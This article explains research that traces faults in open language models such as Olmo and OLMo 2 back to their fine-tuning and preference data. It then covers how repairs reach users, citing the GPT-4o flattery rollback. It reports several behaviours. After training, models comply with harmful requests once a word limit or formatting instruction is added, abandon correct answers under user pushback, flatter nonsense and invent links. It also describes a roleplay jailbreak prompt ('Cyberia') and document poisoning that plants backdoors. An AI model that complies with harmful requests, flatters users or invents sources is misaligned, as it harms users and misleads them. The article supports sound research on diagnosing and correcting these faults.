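- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked all 25,000 training examples with EK-FAC, probes, an AI judge and a method that compares changes in activations. They then removed the top 10% (25% in a second round) and trained a new adapter on the rest. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random.

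Removing the highest-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. The clear exception was refusal, which fell when probes or the judge chose the examples to remove. Removing one probe's choices also seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that training run went badly, and the resulting model behaved like the mid-trained one in every respect.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, or roughly 50 documents, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples chosen for their connection to this behaviour did not make the model produce the phrase less often.

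The ranking methods may have missed the right examples, but two further experiments did not depend on ranking. In the first, Rosser and Lee deleted every double asterisk, the code for bold type, from the training data. The model trained on the edited data used bold in as many of its answers as before. In the second, they trained only on coding problems. All the behaviours except refusal still became more common, though formatting and the validation of feelings increased less than with the full mixture. Training only on science and reasoning problems gave similar results.

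Rosser and Lee also used the coding-only model to confirm that some examples do teach refusal. When they added back the quarter of the data that the judge or a probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned.

### A test with known bad data

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Only the financial examples cause emergent misalignment. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove.

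| How the examples were chosen | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparing activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge nearly matched the known labels. EK-FAC, the method with the most mathematical theory behind it, did little better than chance at reducing misalignment, although it removed more bad examples than the activation method did. Misalignment evidently depends on which bad examples remain as well as how many.

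This was an easy test for the judge because half the data was bad and all the bad examples gave the same recognisable kind of advice. The result shows that attribution can find a conspicuous batch of harmful data, which someone might realistically need to do after adding a doubtful dataset to a training mixture. A method could pass this test and still miss a few subtle examples among thousands of ordinary ones, so the bold-text and coding-only experiments are better evidence that most of the seven behaviours had no small source in the training data.

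### Why deletion failed

Rosser and Lee think fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant character the model had already learned. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes reasoning and instructions, including Tülu 3 data that Ai2 reused for fine-tuning. If the model has learned that assistants who answer coding questions also use bold type and present both sides, fine-tuning it on coding examples could bring out all these habits. Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment similarly, but in their explanation the character is malicious.

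Some of their tests support this. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. In another test, they cut off answers from Ai2's own fine-tuned model just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It usually showed the behaviour too. The exceptions were refusing and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

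The hypothesis does not easily explain the validation of feelings, which fine-tuning apparently taught but filtering did not remove. Rosser and Lee also tried starting from Olmo before mid-training. After four times as much training, the model developed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for feelings, and training on coding alone brought out less of the assistant's behaviour. The coding result fits their idea that mid-training forms much of the character, but the full fine-tuning data could evidently produce the behaviours without that stage. The behaviours may therefore come partly from weak signals spread across most of the fine-tuning examples, as Rosser and Lee also consider. In that case too, deleting a tenth of the data would not help much.

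The reduced set-up limits how far the results apply. Only 49% of the small model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the one Ai2 released. Training on a hundred times more examples, without an adapter, could teach habits that the small run only brought out, and habits learned that way might be easier to trace. Each behaviour had only 100 test questions, so a small benefit from filtering could have gone unnoticed.

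### Finding the stage instead of the examples

Comparing checkpoints takes fewer resources than searching the data. Another MATS project gave the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 nearly 44,000 questions at each stage of its training. Each question implicitly made the model choose between two values, such as respecting intellectual property and pursuing a goal, and the researchers used the answers to rank 265 values.

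The rankings changed most during the supervised fine-tuning for the instruction-following model and during DPO. They changed little during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more cautious, probably because the data included examples written for safety, and DPO partly reversed this. Refusals explain much of the pattern, because they often counted as strong support for the more cautious values.

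The researchers then tried to predict such changes from the training data alone, for Olmo and several other models. Their predictions were usually better than chance, but the researchers called the results somewhat inconclusive. Using 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as using all of it, which suggests that the signal was spread throughout the data. They also point out a weakness of attribution. After DPO, Olmo sometimes encouraged users' psychotic beliefs. The training example with the highest score favoured complying with a user, but the one with the lowest score favoured refusing, and the ranking didn't explain why the first kind had more effect on the model. Since some example must always rank highest, a top score doesn't show that an example made much difference.

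The checkpoints show that someone investigating Olmo's loss of caution should start with the DPO data. But checkpoints can also mislead, because a behaviour may first become visible at a later stage than the one in which the model learned it. Most of the habits that Rosser and Lee studied became common during fine-tuning, but the mid-trained model could already produce many of them once it was answering as an assistant.

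### Tracing an ability to kinds of text

Matlin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, considered influence scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they asked which kinds of text support an ability. They sorted most of Olmo 3's pretraining data into 24 topics and 24 formats, making 576 categories, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. They used a form of influence function with compressed gradients to estimate how much each of about 5.7 million documents affected the model's performance on four multiple-choice benchmarks, and averaged the scores within each category.

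Two of the benchmarks test reasoning, one about everyday social situations (SocialIQA) and one about science. The other two test knowledge of social science and of technical subjects. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the project's web page, reports that the profile for SocialIQA correlated only weakly with the other three (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated strongly with one another (0.76 to 0.86). SocialIQA drew more on literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads, while the others drew on technical documentation. Knowing social science therefore seems to depend on different text from understanding how people behave.

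These are averages per document, so they do not show how much each category contributed in total. The largest category in the full data is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample gave them similar weight.

To test the scores, the team trained Olmo's base model to forget high-scoring documents and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from forgetting random documents on the same topic. On SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents lowered accuracy by 1.60 percentage points more than forgetting the random ones. The difference was 0.20 points for technical knowledge, 0.17 for social science, which was not statistically significant, and slightly negative for science reasoning. The evidence for a causal link is therefore good on only one of the four benchmarks, and the effect there is small. The real test is still to train a model without the documents, which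 is different from training it to forget them.

The whole study took about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly 3% of what Ai2 used to train its 32-billion-weight reasoning model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents the study as work that outsiders could do only with a fully open model. It adds that the findings do not provide a training recipe, such as adding literature to improve social reasoning.

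### What published data makes possible

Published data is most useful when a fault has a small or recognisable source. Willison mentions Anthropic research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large model. Outsiders can at least look for such documents in Olmo's data, which they can't do for most open-weight models. Outsiders can also remove a whole suspect dataset and retrain, as Rosser and Lee did with the risky financial advice.

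Even if no small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour, people can still use the data to rule out explanations. For example, a developer who wanted a model to use less bold type might reasonably remove it from the fine-tuning data. Only someone with that data and the checkpoint from before fine-tuning could find out that this does not work.

Rewriting training examples may work better than deleting them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four open-weight models decline unanswerable questions more often. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers made the models decline more often, and the effect was larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples.

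They repeated the experiment with safety refusals on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2. Rewriting the examples that seemed most helpful raised the model's score on harmful prompts designed to get past its safeguards from 0.792 to 0.880. Rewriting random examples gave 0.795, and deleting the chosen ones gave 0.784. Rewriting the chosen examples also lowered the model's score from 0.516 to 0.252 on a test that includes harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Rosser and Lee had more success deleting refusal examples, but they removed at least four times as large a share of the data and chose it with probes and a judge.

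Rewriting the original answers also teaches the model new behaviour, so its success does not prove that those answers caused the fault. Rewriting is closer to the fine-tuning that anyone can do with downloaded weights and a set of better answers. The original data helps in choosing which questions the better answers should cover, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a habit like telling people their feelings are valid much easier to fix.

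## How preference data creates faults, and how they were traced

Filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning barely changed most of Olmo 3's habits. Researchers have had more success with preference data, the pairs of chosen and rejected answers that developers use in the next stage of training. Each pair shows how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one, and an investigator can compare that difference with how the model changed.

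### One pair in the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the DPO loss for one pair as

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The larger β is, the less the model has to move away from the frozen copy to reach a low loss. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

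Goodfire's June 2026 announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, includes a real preference pair. The prompt describes a fictional world called Cyberia, where ethics do not apply, and tells the model to play a rogue AI that must find a dealer selling a certain substance in discreet packaging. The model plays along in the chosen answer and refuses in the rejected one.

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the compliant answer might be 148 times as likely as before and the refusal 1/148 as likely. The logarithms are then about 5 and −5, σ(0.1 × 10) is 0.73, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. Raising the probability of each token by about 2.5% is enough to make a 200-token answer 148 times as likely.

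The weight on each pair is proportional to 1 − σ, which drops from 0.5 to 0.27 in this example. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The formula doesn't include the reason the chosen answer was preferred. Whoever picked it may have liked its vivid writing or the way it followed instructions. The model could learn either preference, or it could learn that a fictional setting makes a harmful request acceptable, or that refusals are bad in general. Any of these would lower the loss on this pair. Because the same weights process every other prompt, the change can also affect requests unrelated to Cyberia.

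### Who chooses the answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven datasets of human preferences to find out what the choices had in common. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair and had a language model describe the features the autoencoder found. Then they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

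On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read examples and confirmed that many of the losing answers had correctly refused toxic requests, while the winning ones often contained unsafe material. Headings, lists and bold type raised the chance of winning by 19 points. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Developers often mix several such datasets, so they may train a model on contradictory choices without knowing it.

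Other AI models do much of this work now. Ai2 collected answers for OLMo 2 from a pool of 20 models, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one, and an answer picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. The outside models listed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) range from GPT-4o to small, older models such as Falcon 7B. Ai2 had compared several judges while building Tülu 3, and according to *Tulu 3* (2024) it picked GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast. These reasons are sensible but have little to do with whether GPT-4o's choices would teach the model good behaviour.

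A developer can also choose answers by a fixed rule. Dolci, Ai2's collection of post-training data for Olmo 3, includes a preference set of about 260,000 pairs for the 7-billion-weight instruction-following model. In almost half of them, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

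Ai2 had evidence for the rule, though it sounds crude. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 to imitate more of Qwen3-32B's answers, the model got worse. It improved when they paired the same sort of answers with worse ones from the other Qwen model and used DPO. The model learned something from the contrast that it could no longer learn from imitation, but the contrast also included every other difference between the two Qwen models.

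### How unwanted habits get in

Suppose a better writer produced the chosen answer in each of 100 pairs and also tended to write more, so that the chosen answer is longer in 70 of them. A model that learned only to write longer answers would rank those 70 pairs correctly, and its loss would fall even though nobody had wanted longer answers. Length bias is so common that Movva and colleagues had to control for it before they could measure anything else, and Ai2 promoted concise answers when it built the preference data for Olmo 3's instruction-following models.

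Some of these correlations are much harder to guess. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Sustainability seems, from the examples, to have been irrelevant to what people had asked. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the judges described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject even when somebody needs to hear about it.

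The best-documented case of flattery entering this way is in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, then challenged the correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

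Dolci does not contain examples of this behaviour. Only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the user is usually asking for something the model left out. The preference labels also do not favour agreement in general. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

The cause was the pair of models that wrote the answers. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on the pairs from these two models raised Olmo's rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 versions of Olmo on answers from different pairs of models and compared each version's rate with

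ln(*s*⁺ / *s*⁻)

where *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the rates at which the models behind the chosen and rejected answers gave way. This number is 0 if both models give way equally often and about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. It accounted for 76% of the variation in the results.

Training Olmo to imitate the chosen answers, without the rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase. The contrast between the two models therefore caused most of the increase, as it had caused most of the benefit. The result comes from one type of test on student models with 7 to 8 billion weights, so it may not explain flattery in larger assistants, such as that of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

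### Matching pairs to a fault in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traced a fault that nobody had planted. Before DPO, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO it still refused, but when the user added "(no more than 50 words)", it complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The same happened with other harmful requests that came with an instruction about length, tone or format, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-weight model.

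To trace the fault, Xiao and Aranguri expressed both the change in the model and the content of each training pair as directions in the activations. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the combination of DPO and a formatting instruction produced a harmful answer. For each request, they ran the refusal and the harmful answer through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of the 150 resulting vectors is the behaviour vector, *b*.

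They did the same for the training data. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, which gave a vector *d*. They then ranked all the pairs by cosine similarity:

cos(*b*, *d*) = *b* · *d* / (‖*b*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if *b* = (3, 4) and a pair has *d* = (4, 3), both vectors have length 5 and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the pair's chosen and rejected labels were swapped, *d* would be (−4, −3) and the similarity −0.96. A pair with *d* = (4, −3) would score 0. Its two answers might differ only in something unrelated to the fault, such as the chosen one having more headings.

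The highest score in the real data was 0.59. The top five pairs all had prompts asking for something harmful or explicit, such as a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and in each the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. High-ranking prompts often included detailed instructions about tone and format, which suggests how such instructions became linked with compliance. At the bottom of the ranking, the labels favoured refusal, so OLMo 2 was learning from a dataset that was inconsistent about when to refuse. In one of these low-ranking pairs, the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

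As a first check, Xiao and Aranguri added *b* to the activations of the model from before DPO. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly ever with the same requests without one. The direction therefore captured the specific fault and not just a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

### Retraining on the corrected pairs

In the more important test, the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. They measured how often the model gave harmful answers to 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

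| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | The same, and a small drop in school-level mathematics |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 models | 84% | No significant drop in mathematics |

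Xiao and Aranguri compared the behaviour vector with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how toxic each answer was, and the pairs were ranked by the difference. The other was LESS, which estimates influence from gradients. Both did better than the vector when the researchers removed few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of building the vector and of repeating DPO.

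The 84% result may look slightly better than it is, because it comes from the best of several sets of models that the researchers tried removing on the same kind of test. Four ways of ranking the models gave four different sets to remove, and the most effective set came from a variant that compared pairs with each of the 150 vectors separately instead of with their mean. The result is still useful to developers, because leaving four models out of a pool is much easier than checking 378,000 pairs.

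This is about as close as anyone has come to the debugging that programmers do. The researchers found a natural fault, identified training data that contributed to it, changed the data and showed that the fault became much rarer. But they had to know what the fault was before they could build the vector. They also grouped ordinary prompts and training pairs by similarity, without specifying a fault. This revealed a general rise in harmful compliance, but they do not claim that it would have led them to the role of formatting instructions.

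### A fault with no identifiable pairs

Blank and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo 3's habit of giving way to users, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs left the habit about as strong as before. A second method selects pairs that would push a model towards a described behaviour, but no subset of Dolci it selected taught the habit much better than a random subset of the same size.

Random samples showed that about 75,000 pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect, so Ai2 could discard more than 70% of the dataset and still get a model that gave way just as often. Each pair apparently contributes a little to the fault. The OLMo 2 fault was different because, in thousands of pairs, one answer plainly complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

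A developer can still fix the more diffuse fault by changing how it generates the data. Blank and colleagues recommend generating answers with models that give way about equally often, or having a judge select answers from a large pool. The DPO data for Tülu 3 came from such a pool, and Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often after DPO than before. The researchers found the cause by varying the source of the answers, not by inspecting the pairs. When they replaced the answers in the Tülu 3 data with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate of giving way more than doubled.

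Filtering has also worked outside DPO. FAR.AI's *Concept Influence* project scored ordinary fine-tuning examples with a simple vector for harmful behaviour. It reports that training on the safest-looking 5% of the data produced a model as capable as training on the full set, with much less of that behaviour. But keeping only a carefully selected 5% is more drastic than deleting a few examples to correct one habit.

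### Predicting faults before training

The methods above start from a fault in a finished model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict faults from the preference data before running DPO. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging.

They began with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model and fine-tuned it on Dolci's example answers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and ran the preference pairs through both. If a feature is more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, DPO will probably strengthen it. Because individual features can be very narrow, the researchers grouped features that tend to occur together. They also grouped pairs by subject. For each combination they calculated

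Δ = (average difference inside the group of pairs) − (average difference in all other pairs)

where the difference is the feature group's activity in the chosen answer minus its activity in the rejected one. The subtraction is necessary because chosen answers are often longer, and a longer answer activates more features of every kind. Suppose features for refusal are 0.10 less active in the chosen answers about weapons and 0.02 less active elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.08, and the prediction is that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse questions about weapons in particular.

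To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. The researchers expected a lower figure because some of these groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs in Dolci.

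Goodfire's announcement gives only the higher figure. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it is building the method into Silico, a platform it markets to people who train models. The test behind the 0.9 was also narrow, because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the same autoencoder both made the predictions and measured the changes. The result shows that the direction of training can be predicted from the pairs, but not that the method finds nine faults out of ten.

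Anyone can check part of the work using Goodfire's online viewer for the Dolci pairs. The viewer recalculates each signal on two halves of the data and by default hides any signal that points in opposite directions in the two halves.

### What the predictions found

The most serious prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards. Tests confirmed it on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For example, when a user asks for help with a thriller in which a character has illegally converted a handgun to fully automatic fire, the model refuses before DPO and tries to help afterwards. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests.

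A single safety score could easily have hidden this. In Ettinger and colleagues' own tests, the combined safety score of the 7-billion-weight instruction-following model rose slightly during DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, while that of the 32-billion-weight version fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

Other faults appeared only with particular kinds of prompt. When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, the model gave many more links after DPO, and almost all of them were invented. It had learned to imitate the form of a helpful answer without being able to supply real resources. It also began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Blank and colleagues later found that the same dataset had a large effect on a different kind of flattery, so the measured effect depends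 heavily on the test used.

One odd case involved requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The chosen answers described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. Developers are unlikely to think of testing for this, so the case is a strong argument for a method that starts from the data instead of a list of known faults.

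### How well the repairs worked

Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of repair during training. They filtered the data, steered the activations, or added a prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would connect the behaviour with that prompt and not adopt it in general. The fourth, reward shaping, changes what the model gains from each answer. DPO in effect gives an answer the reward

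*r* = β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

and reward shaping replaces the reward that the data implies with *r* − λ*s*, where *s* is a detector's score for the unwanted feature and λ sets the strength of the correction. With a suitable λ, the model no longer gains anything by showing the feature.

They first tested these repairs on faults they had planted. In one experiment they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four repairs made this much rarer. Goodfire says its pipeline also identified the planted data, but the experiment in the paper mainly tests removal. The researchers built the goblin detector from examples they had written for the purpose, so they already knew what to look for.

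Natural faults were harder to repair:

| Fault after DPO on Dolci | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Refusals recovered, most consistently with reward shaping |
| Inventing links on sensitive subjects | Fewer links, a statistically reliable improvement, but still more than before DPO |
| Praising nonsense about physics | Somewhat less praise, not statistically reliable |
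| Writing distasteful fan fiction | Somewhat less, not statistically reliable |
| Recognising which benchmark a question came from | Somewhat less, not statistically reliable |

Reward shaping had an advantage over filtering in the first case. Deleting pairs can at most stop the model from learning to comply with harmful requests, while a larger λ can make it refuse them more often than it did before DPO. The models also kept much of the general improvement from DPO. The researchers left the added prompt out of the safety comparison because it did not give consistent improvements.

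The fan-fiction result suggests why the other repairs fell short. The researchers removed the relevant pairs by searching for telltale words, but DPO still made the model more willing to write the stories. They then found many more similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. DPO was probably amplifying something the model had learned earlier, and other pairs about fiction may have been enough to bring it out.

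Related behaviours also tend to change together. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold type, the model often used fewer tables, emoji and dashes as well. This helps a developer who wants plainer answers, but it makes it harder to stop flattery about physics while keeping the model polite. Filtering out the relevant tokens or shaping the reward brought formatting closest to its earlier level.

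Movva and colleagues had a clearer success with human preference data. They swapped the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which users had voted against a refusal, then trained a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its scores on other subjects did not fall. However, it was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, which makes it a poor guide to safety, and they did not train an assistant with it.

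### What the finished weights leave out

Someone with only OLMo 2's final weights could have discovered that a word limit makes the model comply with harmful requests, and could have fine-tuned it to refuse. But to diagnose the fault, Xiao and Aranguri also needed the checkpoint from just before DPO, which let them show that the fault was new and calculate the vectors. They needed the 378,000 pairs to match those vectors to a cause, and a record of which model had written each answer to remove four models' answers. They also needed the training recipe, because a different recipe might have changed the result for reasons unrelated to the data.

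Bhalla and colleagues depended on the same kind of access. Ai2 (2026) quotes Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, as saying that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Ai2 was promoting its own releases, but Blank and colleagues also needed such access, and they limited their study to the OLMo and Tülu families because so few developers publish both the data and the checkpoints.

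Public preference data can be useful even with a model whose own training data is secret. The Goodfire team studied how Dolci affects Llama 3.1 8B by post-training Meta's base model themselves. A company can use their results to predict what will happen if it trains Llama on Dolci, but not to explain a fault in the assistant that Meta released, because Meta trained that assistant on preference pairs it has not published.

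## Getting a repair to the people who run the model

Someone who repairs an open-weight model corrects only their own copy. The other copies still have the fault, and neither the repairer nor the original developer can change them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. When an update made the hosted GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working and people can go on sharing them.

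### Derivatives

Many people run only a derivative of the developer's model, such as a fine-tuned version, a quantised copy, or a merge, which combines the weights of several models. If the original weights are *W* and fine-tuning changed them by *D*, the derivative's weights are *W* + *D*. When the developer publishes a corrected model, *W* + *F*, the derivative stays the same. Its maintainer has to notice the correction, build *W* + *F* + *D* and test the result, because *D* came from training the old weights and may interfere with *F*. For a quantised copy, somebody has to round the corrected weights again.

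Popular models have many derivatives. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba puts the Qwen total at more than 300,000. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had given two figures for Qwen, 113,000 and over 200,000, the larger of which included every model tagged "Qwen". With counts this far apart, a developer would struggle even to list the people who need a fix.

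Models derived from a released model can have derivatives of their own. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations, though only two of its 18 direct derivatives had descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the share of downloads going to models two or more steps from the original at only 7%.

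However, a single step, such as converting the file format, is enough to put a copy outside the developer's control. People who run models on ordinary computers often use GGUF, a file format for compressed models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published 54. *Darwin Family* (2026), which describes a set of merged models, reports about 33,000 downloads of the developers' own files and 63,600 of other people's conversions.

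Hugging Face found that the 200 most popular models received 49.6% of downloads, so corrections to a few hundred repositories could reach a large share of future downloads.

### Old versions

People also keep using models that have successors. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, list total downloads up to 23 May 2026:

| Older model | Downloads | Later version | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
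| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | v0.3 | 31.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million | V3-0324 | 5.2 million |

The older models have had more time to accumulate downloads, so these totals do not show which version people choose today. Download counts also measure use only roughly. Automated tests inflate them, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download.

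The AI Wire reported more recently that none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face came out in 2026, and that 13 are dated 2022. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face gives everything uploaded before March 2022 the same date, so some of those 13 may be older. Many of these downloads are of small models built for narrow tasks, not chatbots.

The best evidence comes from software that has models built into it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 310 open-source projects. The projects changed their models in 14.4% of cases and their ordinary software libraries in 38.1%. When they did change models, they mostly added new ones and left the old ones in place. Additions made up 88.6% of the model changes, and only 3.1% replaced one model with another. For libraries, 38.9% of changes were updates to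 a new version, which is how bug fixes usually arrive. The study tracked the models used in each project's code, so it would probably miss a correction uploaded under an unchanged name.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A company that hosts its model can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing an update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back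 ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to install anything. OpenAI could go back to a working version without first finding the cause.

OpenAI later said that several changes had combined badly. One added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a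 test for flattery, and it released the update anyway.

Outsiders could see the flattery and publish examples, but they could not examine the rewards, remove one change at a time or compare the two sets of weights. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and later admitted that it had explained too little in its release notes about what had changed. Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second was still an "early assessment" that nobody outside the company could check.

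### What users of a hosted model cannot do

The rollback depended on OpenAI agreeing that the behaviour was a fault. If OpenAI had kept the flattering version, users could have written instructions asking for blunter answers, but they could not have retrained the model. The rollback also took the flattering version away from anyone who preferred it. Someone with downloaded weights can keep any version, and can check a claimed fix by running the old and new weights on the same prompts.

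People can also lose access to a hosted model that has nothing wrong with it. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

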